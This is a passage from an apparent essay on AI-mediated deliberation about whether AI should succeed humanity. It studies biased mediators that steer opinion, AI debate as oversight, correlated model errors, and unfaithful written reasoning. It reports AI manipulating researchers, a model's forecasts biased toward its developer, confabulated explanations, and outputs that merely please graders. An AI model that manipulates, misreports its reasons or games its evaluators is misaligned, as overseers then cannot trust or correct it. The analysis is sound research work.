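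To check whether bias in the machine had caused the shifts, Tessler and colleagues measured how often its statements leaned further toward "agree" than the group's middle opinion, and whether groups that saw more of these statements moved toward "agree". The estimated effect was 0.11 (standard error 0.07), which is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.25, so there may still have been some effect. Groups also converged when they preferred a human mediator's statement, which suggests that reading a good compromise changes people's minds whoever writes it.

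### The 2026 assessment

In a later paper on the machine, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, much of the same team (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) starts from a problem described by the political scientist James Fishkin. It is hard for a democratic process to include everyone, give them equal influence and have them think carefully, all at once. A national election does the first two, and a citizens' assembly does the last two. The team thinks AI mediation could ease the conflict between these goals, but that it needs much more testing first.

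The experiments used groups of up to five, and nobody knows whether the machine would work as well for a thousand people. Tessler and colleagues worry that its statements might be short and bland, and that people would struggle to tell whether a statement reflected real opinions or ones the model had made up. They suggest working in layers. A thousand people could form 100 tables of ten, each with its own statement. The machine would then write a statement of common ground for every ten tables, and a final one based on the ten that result. Participants could inspect the statements at every layer.

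Including all eight billion people alive would take ten layers of ten-person tables. The seating plan could affect the verdict. Suppose 400 people in the thousand oppose succession. If the organisers spread them evenly, each table has four, and all 100 statements might lean in favour. If they seat like-minded people together, 40 tables produce statements against succession, and the next layer has to deal with the disagreement.

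The machine also doesn't check facts, and it relies on people writing what they really think. Someone who learned how it worked might exaggerate their opinion to move the statement toward their view.

### How a mediator can shape the verdict

A mediator can influence a group through the words it chooses, the common ground it looks for, its predictions of how people would rank the drafts, and pressure to agree.

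The evidence on wording comes mostly from writing assistants that researchers biased on purpose. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that favoured one side. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), people who used the biased assistant were twice as likely to write in agreement with it, and most didn't notice the bias. *Reactive Writers* (2026) looks at how this might happen. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the opinionated assistant showed them. This evidence isn't strictly causal, so it is more useful for explaining the influence than measuring it.

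*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) tested conversations with AI rather than AI writing help. The researchers randomly assigned people to talk with a liberal, conservative or neutral model and measured how their opinions changed. On a political quiz, the neutral model refused to take a position on 76% of the questions, while the liberal model answered all of them. An AI mediating a debate on succession could have a bias that is less obvious than this.

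None of these experiments tested a biased mediator in a group. Group members might catch slanted wording that a lone writer would miss, or they might trust it more because everyone else seems to accept it. AI help with wording doesn't always change opinions. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested messages. That person's partner rated the conversation more highly, but neither person's policy positions changed. This suggests that a mediator could improve the tone of a debate on succession without changing how people vote, if it didn't change the content of the arguments.

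A mediator can also steer a group by choosing which proposals to develop, even if nobody intends it to. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 225 groups of three discussed how to divide real donations among charities. Each group had one discussion without AI, one with an AI facilitator that mostly summarised, and one with a facilitator that looked for problems such as agreeing too early. The researchers told neither facilitator to favour a charity, but the Global Fund for Women received 3.8 percentage points less of the budget with the summarising facilitator than without AI, and 5.5 points less with the one that looked for problems. Transcripts suggest that the facilitators repeated unusual proposals, which then became starting points for the rest of the group.

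Parisi and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. It is also weaker than it looks if their test counted the three members of each group as independent, because most groups ended close to agreement. Still, a shift of 5.5 points would reverse a 52–48 vote. Participants preferred having a facilitator, often because the discussion felt more inclusive, but they didn't speak more equally or agree significantly more with one. That people liked a mediator is therefore poor evidence that it treated them fairly.

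The predicted rankings matter because the Habermas Machine discards most drafts before any person sees them. Suppose three members of a group prefer one draft and two prefer another, and the model has an independent 70% chance of predicting each person's preference correctly. It would choose the majority's preferred draft only 58% of the time. Errors that always affect the same people are worse because those people lose in every round. Tessler and colleagues warn that models may be less accurate for people who don't write standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings, but this wouldn't work if delegates had replaced the participants.

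The Habermas Machine's design creates pressure to agree, since both its training and its simulated election reward statements that people will approve. One easy way to win approval is to be vague. On Habermolt, where delegates deliberate for absent users, the winning statements scored poorly on whether they were specific enough to act on. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, but they may not have noticed it, since most people who used a biased writing assistant didn't notice its influence.

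It is easier to tell whether a facilitator helps when a question has a correct answer. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), each member of a group knew different facts about the options, and the group had to combine them to find the best one. An AI facilitator led people to share more facts, but the groups were no more likely to choose correctly. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) used a similar task, choosing whom to hire, with 138 groups of three. The researchers hid the candidates' qualities from the facilitator so that it would not know the right choice. For succession, researchers can't hide the relevant information, because a model learns about AI and humanity in pretraining, and they have no known answer to compare a group's verdict with.

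### Does aiming at consensus hide conflict?

Some critics think the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never proposed designing deliberation to produce consensus. On this reading, some consensus is a precondition for the right kind of discussion rather than its goal. Palomo Hernández adds that the choice of what to optimise, the training data and the voting rule all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. A group might approve a statement that leaves its real conflict unresolved, then face that conflict again when it has to act.

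The designers' 2026 paper defends seeking common ground in general terms, without answering these critics by name. Tessler and colleagues use "common ground" to mean claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe them. A statement can also describe what the group disagrees about, and people can accept a result as fair without liking it. The paper treats the machine's statements as proposals that people are free to revise or reject.

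This is a good defence of what a mediator could do, but it is less convincing for the machine the researchers tested, because they selected its statements for predicted approval and didn't separately reward it for describing disagreements accurately. A group might approve a pleasant statement that avoids its disagreement as readily as an honest account of it.

Zaghouani proposes that every statement include a "tension" line naming the conflicts that remain. The mediator would also score each draft as αE + βC + γD − δR. E is predicted approval, C is how well the draft covers the main groups of opinion, D is how well it covers minority opinions, and R measures the important criticisms it leaves out. A high δ sharply lowers a draft's score if it drops a believer's objection to succession, but with a high α the draft can still score better without the objection if dropping it raises predicted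 approval. Zaghouani wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree on limits for these weights in advance.

Participants could also challenge any clause that misrepresents them. The system would find out whose opinions influenced a clause by removing one person's contribution and generating the statement again. The design is a blueprint, so its effect on real groups is unknown.

### Two statements for the same group

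In an illustrative case, five people discuss whether AI systems should inherit the future, and a mediator drafts two statements:

- **No irreversible step for now.** People should stay in control while they learn whether AI systems can be conscious and what they would do with power.
- **Prepare for worthy successors.** AI systems should inherit nothing unless they are conscious, kind and willing to protect the people who remain, so we should start working out how to build and recognise such systems.

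Each person rates both statements from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

| Person's main concern | No irreversible step for now | Prepare for worthy successors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believes God put humans in charge | 6 | 5 |
| Wants her grandchildren to decide | 6 | 5 |
| Doubts that machines can feel | 6 | 5 |
| Would welcome happy AI successors | 5 | 7 |
| Thinks succession is coming anyway | 5 | 7 |
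| Average | 5.6 | 5.8 |

All five agree at least somewhat with both statements, so the mediator could honestly offer either as common ground. If it showed only one, the group would probably approve it and spend the next round improving it. The first statement would lead them to discuss what they need to learn before reconsidering, and the second would lead them to discuss what makes a successor worthy. The religious member gave the second a 5 because she agrees that any powerful machine should meet strict standards, but in that discussion she would be helping to plan something she thinks nobody should do.

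The second statement also makes succession sound like something to prepare for. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) warns that AI systems can make social arrangements seem inevitable, which discourages people from imagining that they could change them.

If the mediator offers both statements, the winner depends on the counting rule. The first wins a head-to-head vote by 3 to 2, but the second has the higher average. A wrong prediction about any one of the first three people would reverse the head-to-head vote, and the group might then never see the statement most of them prefer. If both statements ended with a tension line, such as "We disagree about whether AI systems should ever inherit the future", the religious member could approve either one without seeming to accept succession.

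### From policy questions to succession

In the Habermas Machine experiments, an AI mediator helped people find common ground on difficult questions, and some participants changed their minds. But the participants all lived in one country, and a later government could reverse most of the policies they discussed. The researchers also screened the questions to reduce the risk of offensive comments, and the citizens' assembly heard no experts. A debate on succession would need to draw on evidence about AI consciousness, include people from every culture and deal with views that others find offensive.

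Opinions on succession might be easier to change than opinions on Brexit, since many people have never thought about it. Parisi and colleagues found larger shifts for charities on which people's allocations had varied more, so a mediator might also have more influence where opinions vary widely. But people with firm religious objections may be as hard to sway as voters were on Brexit. A mediator could then produce a majority for succession by swaying the undecided, without reducing the strongest disagreement.

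The designers could measure this influence before relying on a mediator. They could randomly assign groups to a mediator that looks for reasons to wait or one that looks for ways to prepare, then compare the votes. An 80% chance of detecting a 5.5-point difference would require about 1,300 people per mediator if votes were independent, and more in practice because group members influence one another. That is affordable for a decision of this size, though the test would have to include the people whom models predict least accurately.

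Mediation by text alone may also leave out the personal contact that a decision about succession needs. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic deliberation. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people who never meet may not build the trust and empathy that come from talking face to face. Someone deciding whether humanity should continue might need to hear another person explain why that matters to them.

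AI is also a party to this dispute in a way that it isn't in a dispute about prisons. Some people who oppose succession may refuse to let an AI system draft the terms of the discussion. If they stay away, the mediator will find common ground only among people already comfortable with AI.

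## Checking the result without rerunning it

The designers would have nothing to compare the simulation's verdict on succession with. The human reflection it replaces would never have happened, and if people could carry it out as a check, they wouldn't need the simulation. Simulated philosophers could also sincerely claim to have settled the question when their argument was nonsense. Repeating the debate with the same models would mostly repeat the same mistakes.

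The designers have options that take less work than a full rerun. They can read a random sample of the debate, have AI systems argue about where it went wrong, try the same method on moral questions from the past, or vary the set-up to find out what the verdict depends on.

### Random audits

Suppose auditors pick 300 of the debate's 1.8 million speeches at random and look for faults, such as a false claim, a misquoted opponent or a delegate that has lost track of whom it represents. If 1% of all speeches are faulty, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Finding no faults would be good evidence that fewer than one speech in a hundred is faulty, though nearly 18,000 could still be. Reading the sample would take one person about 15 hours.

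An audit like this is almost useless if the verdict depends on a single bad speech. A sample of 300 of the 1.8 million speeches has a one in 6,000 chance of including it. For an even chance, auditors would have to read 900,000 speeches, which would take one person more than twenty years of full-time work. They could use AI to read more, if they trusted it.

People checking the result would do better to concentrate on speeches that came just before a delegate switched sides. If there were 3,000 of these, they could read them all in about 150 hours. That would catch a fallacy that changed votes immediately, but it could miss a bad argument that shifted what later speakers assumed long before anyone changed sides.

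Checking a sample of the speeches can't reveal an argument that nobody made. If an early summary left out the best objection to succession, the verdict could be wrong even if every later speech were faultless. Auditors also have to agree on what counts as a fault. They would agree about a misquotation, but supporters and opponents of succession might disagree about whether it is a mistake to call attachment to humanity a prejudice.

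### Having AI systems argue about the result

A critic who is rewarded for finding a bad step is more likely to find it than an auditor who checks steps at random. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. Each system tries to expose the other's mistakes, and the argument narrows until the judge has only one small point to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about a large piece of software in which the two sides argue about one function, then one line in it, and finally which version of a library is installed, which a person can quickly look up.

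The judge can find the disputed speech in a succession debate of 1.8 million speeches in 21 steps. Suppose two systems agree on how the debate began but disagree on how it should have ended. The judge asks each system for the state of the debate after speech 900,000. If their answers match, the dispute lies in the second half, and if not, it lies in the first. The judge then keeps halving the remaining part until one speech is left, which takes no more than 21 halvings because 2^21 is about 2.1 million.

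The judge's next step depends on what the two systems disagree about. If they disagree about whether the model really produced that speech, and the software saved every random choice, a computer can settle the matter by regenerating the speech, which would show whether anyone had tampered with the record. But if they disagree about whether a believer's delegate was right to drop her objection at that point, regenerating the speech won't help, and the judge must be able to recognise the right answer.

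*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the standard result that, with enough rounds of debate, a judge with little computing power can check answers to any problem in a class called PSPACE. These are problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. But the paper also argues that AI's main advantage over people may be that it has learned facts they haven't. If a debate on succession came down to a claim about consciousness that only the AI systems knew enough to assess, a human judge couldn't settle it.

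### Arguments that nobody can untangle

A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the opponent can't find the false one, even when both know one exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared in earlier experiments. In their solution, one debater (the prover) breaks a claim into parts, and the other (the estimator) estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover must then pick one of these estimates and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can locate an error, the estimator wins, so the prover gains nothing by making an argument impossible to follow.

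This only works for arguments that are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't overturn the conclusion. The procedure rejects unstable arguments even if they are correct.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a simpler version with stronger guarantees. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Her opponent, Bob, can either pick one of these to argue about or show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in a few of them, in which case she loses.

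For example, suppose Alice claims that 70 of 100 delegates favour succession. If there is no majority, at least 20 of those 70 votes must be wrong, and Bob would find a wrong vote about 97% of the time by checking ten at random. If she claims only 51 votes, a single wrong one would remove the majority, and ten checks would find it only about 20% of the time. Bob would do better to object that her claim is too sensitive to a single error.

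Arguments usually have several levels, and Bob has to pick a false claim at each. If he has a one in four chance of doing so at each level, he reaches the bottom of a five-level argument once in 1,024 attempts on average. About 3,000 attempts would expose a false conclusion 95% of the time, and each attempt ends with one small question for a human judge. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking for answers.

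A random audit would almost certainly miss a single decisive speech, but Bob could reject a verdict that depends on one as too sensitive. He could reject it just as easily if the speech were a brilliant and correct argument. Such caution is reasonable when the verdict is yes to succession, since humans can ask again. But it may also mean that no close verdict, whether yes or no, can pass.

### The human judge

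These proofs assume that the judge answers each small question correctly. That is a fair simplification for questions about library versions. But "Is attachment to one's own species a bias?" is also a small question, and people who have thought about it carefully give opposite answers, so a debate that narrowed to it would end with the judge's opinion.

Real judges also make mistakes on questions that do have answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the general topic. The share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after participants read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. This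 is encouraging, but guessing would have given 50%. A single AI adviser that argued for one side didn't help.

Weighted voting among several human judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results with AI judges were less reliable. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about weak judges, so it is too early to say when AI can replace the human judge.

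A debate can also mislead a judge who gets the answer right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that AI systems could establish a true claim while steering how the judge interprets the evidence. For instance, a judge might correctly conclude that machines can suffer, but also come to believe that this settles who should inherit the future.

Even a debate method that worked well on average might not be good enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that training AI systems through debate could cap the share of their outputs that are misaligned. It assumes that the stakes are low, so that a few bad outputs do little harm. Succession is a single decision with extremely high stakes, and even if 99% of a system's answers are sound, its answer about succession could be one of the rest.

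### Why mathematics is easier to check

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and have a fairly small program confirm that every step follows from earlier ones. A proof that passes can be accepted even if it is thousands of pages long and comes from an AI that nobody trusts. Li and colleagues list automatically verifiable proofs among the signals that have made it possible to train AI systems to reason so well.

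Mathematicians who work without such software make mistakes too, but they can usually agree on what went wrong. An earlier version of the paper on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of the authors found the error and corrected the definition.

The designers could formalise parts of the succession debate so that software can check them. In the example with 100 deliberators, software could confirm that the critical-level group changes its vote at a threshold of about 9.6. It could also confirm that a given set of premises implies that humanity should be succeeded, but not that the premises are true, and nearly all the disagreement is about the premises. Still, each side would have to list its assumptions in a formal version, and the judges could then ignore whatever follows automatically from them.

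### Tests against history

Researchers could test the method on the past, since nobody can check it against the future. They could train a model only on text from before 1850 and have it simulate people of that time in a long debate about slavery or votes for women. If the simulated people reached views that most real people adopted later, the method would have predicted some moral change.

In *ProgressGym* (2024), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues built tools for related experiments. They used text from the 13th to the 21st century to make two models for each century, and summarised each model's values as 19 numbers based on its answers to moral questions. In one task, an AI learns the preferences of one century after another and scores higher the closer it comes to the values of later centuries. With one training method, an AI that continued the recent trend scored higher than one that only copied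 current preferences, but with another it scored lower. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

These models are a poor test of foresight because all of them started from Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text. Even the 13th-century version might therefore have learned that slavery is wrong. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that their models have limited ability to reflect how values changed.

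Researchers have since trained models from scratch on old text alone. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe TypewriterLM, which learned from 54 billion tokens of English text published between 1700 and 1913. They asked it and several similar models about historical events, using events before the cutoff date to test competence and later ones to check whether modern text had leaked into the training data.

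| Model | Training text | Earlier events, with the right year | Earlier events, at least some real knowledge | Later events, at least some real knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| talkie | Up to 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Leaks look rare, but the models with the fewest leaks also contained the least knowledge. TimeCapsuleLLM, the one closest to an 1850 cutoff, could reproduce almost nothing about its own period and would be very bad at moral philosophy. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) estimates that talkie's developers could collect enough text from before 1931 to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be far weaker than the models anyone would choose for a debate on succession,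 and there is much less text from before 1850.

### Leaks and hindsight

Even a small leak can spoil the test if it concerns the moral change in question. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM knew about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to a long-running series that began before 1913. Library records listed the series under its starting date, so later volumes passed the filter. They could spot this leak because the Act has a name and a date. They warn that social values from after 1913 would be much harder to detect.

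Modern values can also enter a model after pretraining. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate talkie's answers while training it to follow instructions, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after this training. A modern judge can presumably pass on views about women's rights in the same way. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues allowed only training answers whose words, apart from a short list of function words, came from an old source passage.

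Old text is also culturally narrow. TypewriterLM was trained mostly on American and British books, but *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918, which would let researchers try the test in another culture.

Even with a capable model that had no information from after 1850, researchers would have to choose which moral changes to test, and they would naturally choose those they approve of. Eugenics was more respectable in 1920 than in 1850, so a test that scored models on how close they came to the values of 1920 would have rewarded support for it. Scoring them against today's values would avoid this problem, but it assumes that people today are right.

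Real moral change also had causes other than reflection. Slavery in the United States ended after a civil war, and wars and new kinds of work helped women win the vote. Even a perfect simulation of people thinking calmly from 1850 onward might therefore reach different conclusions from the ones people actually reached. Abolitionists and campaigners for women's votes had also published their arguments by 1850, so a model could pick the winning side from its training text without discovering anything. A harder and more relevant test would use views that hardly anyone defended at the time.

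There are few clear cases to test a procedure on, so a good score could be luck. On ten yes-or-no questions, a procedure that guessed at random would get at least eight right about 5% of the time. If researchers tried 36 such procedures and kept the best, there would be about an 87% chance that it got at least eight right.

Failing the test would be more informative than passing it. A procedure whose simulated people still defended slavery after a century of debate would be a bad choice for deciding humanity's future, whatever the explanation. If they came to oppose slavery, they might have reasoned well, or the answer might have come from a misdated book in the training data.

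### Running the debate 36 ways

The designers could also rerun the debate with different choices and see whether the verdict changes. Three idealization procedures, four models and three pretraining corpora make 36 combinations. At the earlier estimate of about $216,000 a run for speeches and cached rereading, all 36 would cost about $7.8 million, and they could run at the same time. Training would cost much more, because each of the four models would need a version for each corpus. Adding different text only near the end of pretraining, as Tice and colleagues did with their small models, would be cheaper.

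Suppose the result is 20 verdicts for succession and 16 against. In this illustration, they break down as follows:

| Choice | Verdicts for succession |
| --- | --- |
| Procedure that removes species attachment | 11 of 12 |
| Procedure that lets each person decide | 8 of 12 |
| Procedure that keeps species attachment | 1 of 12 |
| Each of the four models | 5 of 9 |
| First corpus | 7 of 12 |
| Second corpus | 7 of 12 |
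| Third corpus | 6 of 12 |

The verdict depends mostly on the procedure and little on the model or the corpus. The 20–16 majority is not evidence for the verdict, because the designers could have reversed it by including a second procedure that keeps species attachment. They should report that the verdict depends on whether such attachment is a bias, and let people decide that question.

Running every combination is better than changing one choice at a time because choices can interact. For example, a corpus full of stories about kind robots might matter only when delegates are free to keep their loyalty to humanity. The designers should also repeat each combination several times, since its verdict might vary between runs. Even then, the test covers only the alternatives someone thought to include.

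### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

If all 36 runs gave the same verdict, it would be tempting to count them as 36 witnesses. They would be much weaker evidence than that if the models tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula converts k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ten models and a correlation of 0.6, n is 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because n cannot exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

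Measured correlations are often in this range. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4 independent judges. The correlation can be higher on forecasting questions, which are closer to predicting how AI successors would behave. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 among three models on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula, those three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters.

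Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to unanimous verdicts. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the two contradict each other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models counted as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would count as four to six independent judges.

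Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. In a study of more than 350 models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, which raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models from different companies.

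A low average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues found that when a smaller group of judges shares a blind spot, the average correlation can fall while the majority verdict gets worse. All these studies used questions with answer keys. Succession has no answer key, so nobody can measure how correlated models' errors on it are. Models trained on similar text, and trained in similar ways to defer to people, may well share more errors on this question than on ordinary ones.

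### Whether written reasoning shows a model's reasons

If models agree, the designers can look for the reason in what each one wrote before it voted. This written reasoning helps them find factual mistakes and gaps in an argument, but it is a less reliable guide to what caused the vote, because a model produces its explanation in the same way as any other text. Qiu and colleagues cite evidence that models can make up plausible explanations of their values from the surrounding context. Claude's forecasts about the AI bubble, for example, were biased toward Anthropic, and the bias would have been easy to miss in any single answer.

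Asking the models to reason more doesn't make them more independent either. When Kohli told the nine judges to reason in writing before answering, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Nine similar explanations for a verdict on succession could therefore all contain the same mistake.

The reruns used to distinguish drift from persuasion can also test whether a delegate's stated reason decided its vote. If a delegate writes that it supports succession because the successors would be happy, but still votes yes when given strong evidence that they would feel nothing, that reason probably wasn't decisive. The designers can also change something that no transcript mentions, such as which company would build the successors. If 40 of 100 delegates vote yes when one company would build them and 60 when another would, and none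 mentions the company, the transcripts omit an influence that could decide the verdict. These experiments are better evidence than the delegates' explanations, but they can only reveal an influence that someone has thought to vary.

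## Trusting AI to help decide whether to trust AI

Most practical ways of checking a simulated reflection use AI as a critic, a judge or a reader of transcripts. People would therefore need a reason to trust AI systems before using them to decide how far to trust AI.

Suppose an AI runs the reflection and concludes that humanity should be succeeded because AI systems would govern the future more wisely. People have a reason to believe this only if the AI judges such questions well, which is part of what they were trying to find out. Anyone who doubts AI judgment would have to set that doubt aside to accept the conclusion, so the conclusion can't resolve it.

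The problem is less severe for some verdicts. If the case for succession is that the successors would be very happy, their wisdom matters less, though people still have to trust the AI's conclusions about happiness. A verdict against succession can be useful even from an AI that nobody trusts. If an AI warns that AI systems are bad at moral judgment, either it judges well and people should listen, or it judges badly and the warning is true of at least that AI.

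Living people face a similar problem when they decide whether humans should stay in charge, because they rely on human judgment, which supporters of succession think is poor. So circularity alone can't be a reason to prefer one side.

### Harmless circles and bad ones

The philosopher William Alston called this kind of problem epistemic circularity in a 1986 paper. Someone might try to show that their senses are reliable by listing times their senses were right, such as when they saw a bus and there was a bus, or heard rain and it was raining. The list doesn't include the claim that the senses are reliable, so the argument isn't circular in the ordinary way, but the person knows about the bus and the rain only through their senses.

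Alston thought that other basic sources of belief, such as memory, have the same problem. If circularity were enough to discredit a source, people would have to give up nearly everything they believe. But he also saw that a crystal-ball gazer could use the same argument, by looking into the ball again to confirm that it had been right. In later work he argued that people can reasonably keep using a well-established source if its results don't contradict one another too badly and it supports itself in ways that could have failed. The senses pass because people use them to make predictions that could have turned out false.

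An AI's approval of its own judgment is strong evidence only if an AI with bad judgment would probably have failed the same test. Let p be the probability that an AI judges well, before anyone asks it to assess itself. Suppose an AI with good judgment always approves of its own judgment, and one with bad judgment does so with probability q. After the AI approves of itself, the probability that it judges well is p / (p + (1 − p)q). If p is 50% and q is 1, the result is still 50%, so the approval provides no evidence. If q is 0.2, the result rises to 83%.

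AI is not yet a basic source in Alston's sense, because people can check much of its work without relying on AI. They can compare its forecasts with what happens and run its code. In philosophy, though, the main independent check is human philosophical judgment, and people may not understand that judgment well enough to use it as a test.

### Wei Dai's doubts about recognising good philosophy

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Wei Dai, 2019) describes philosophy as what people do with confusing questions for which they have no established method. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how it should work. A proof can settle an argument in mathematics, but perhaps no fixed number of rounds of debate would settle every argument in philosophy. Dai compares philosophy to a theoretical computer that can keep revising its answer. It may eventually reach the right answer and stop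 changing it, but an observer can't tell whether the current answer is final.

Developers could train an AI to imitate philosophical reasoning, which Dai divides into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing how one does both as one learns. An AI might learn to evaluate arguments roughly as philosophers do. It would have much more trouble learning how they come up with new ideas, because there are few examples, or how their thinking changes, because most of that can't be observed. Unless people understood how philosophers reason, they couldn't tell whether the AI would eventually reach the same answers.

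Developers might settle for an AI that only evaluates arguments, and search for the argument it rates highest. That search could find the best argument anyone has ever made about whether humanity should be succeeded, or one that exploits a mistake in the ratings.

In a later post, *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compares getting AI to do philosophy with getting it to draw hands. Early image generators often gave people six fingers. Anyone could see the mistake, and developers, who understood hands well, could photograph more of them. Philosophy also has few good examples to learn from, but people can't easily produce more or tell whether an AI is improving, and they don't have a clear account of what makes an example good.

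Human graders may be unable to distinguish good philosophy from philosophy that merely looks good. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate systems are good philosophers, and graders approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. They would approve 9 good systems and 18 bad ones. If developers then trained the systems to please the graders until 90% of the bad ones also passed, the graders would approve 9 good systems and 81 bad ones. One in ten approved systems would be good, the same proportion as among all the candidates, so approval would no longer help identify the good philosophers.

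A commenter on the post objected that philosophy is only one case of a general problem, since an AI might also propose economic policies that look good but aren't. Dai replied that a country can probably recover from a bad economic policy. Humanity may not be able to recover from a mistaken decision to be succeeded.

Another suggestion, in the comments on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, is to build many models of philosophical reasoning and compare them with one another and with human reasoning that wasn't used to build them. Developers would look for an action that was acceptable under most of the models, even if not all of them ranked it first. Dai thinks this could work but is risky, because there may be classes of philosophical problem that nobody knows to test for. Whether to hand the world to our own creations could belong to such a class, since no one has faced that choice before.

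### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), is more hopeful. He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He thinks an important use of philosophy is extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. For instance, people know what honesty requires between friends, but an AI that can predict exactly how someone will react to every sentence needs a more detailed idea of honesty.

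He calls the philosophy he wants "human-like" because there may be no objectively correct way to extend some concepts. For example, people with the same moral starting points might extend them differently when deciding whether to use pigs in medical experiments. If neither way is objectively right, an AI should use the one that humans would endorse on reflection. A superintelligence would presumably be able to do this because it would know how humans would reason, so he thinks the main difficulty is getting it to reason that way itself.

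Carlsmith thinks that developers can start, before solving philosophy, with AI systems that follow instructions and don't try to seize power. An AI needs little philosophy to recognise that killing everyone or escaping human control is wrong, and it can often ask when it is unsure about a subtler question. People could then use these systems to learn how to build ones they would trust with harder questions. His methods include training on excellent examples of philosophical reasoning, having skilled people evaluate arguments they couldn't have produced, and studying how AI systems change when they reflect.

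He also concedes that ethics never provides the feedback that eventually shows whether a forecast was right, and that everyone might come to agree on the wrong answer to an ethical question. He grants that human ways of doing ethics may be peculiar to humans, in which case an AI might not pick them up while learning science. He also accepts that when a question needs subtle philosophy and a wrong answer could be permanent, an AI's concepts and reasoning may have to be much closer to ours. Deciding who inherits the future seems to be such a question.

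His most worrying concession is about manipulation. People can't postpone that problem until better AI arrives, because the systems that help with the research may already be able to manipulate the researchers. Asking people for guidance doesn't always help. An AI might know that people will approve of a conversation if it is described one way and object if it is described another way. The AI would then have to decide which description was fair before it could ask them whether it was being manipulative.

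Dai commented that the essay underestimates the difficulty. Human feedback is slow and expensive, and human graders may be unreliable when a superhuman system is trying to satisfy them. An AI could also seem philosophically competent while lacking some important part of human reasoning. He added that philosophers disagree so much that much of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers would seemingly have to impose one tradition on everyone, reproduce every tradition along with its mistakes, or find some compromise, and he finds none of these acceptable.

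An AI that reasons in ways humans would endorse might keep a human attachment to humanity, so people would again dispute whether that attachment is a bias. Carlsmith acknowledges that people also disagree about whose way of reasoning an AI should follow, and he doesn't try to settle that question.

### A ladder of evaluators

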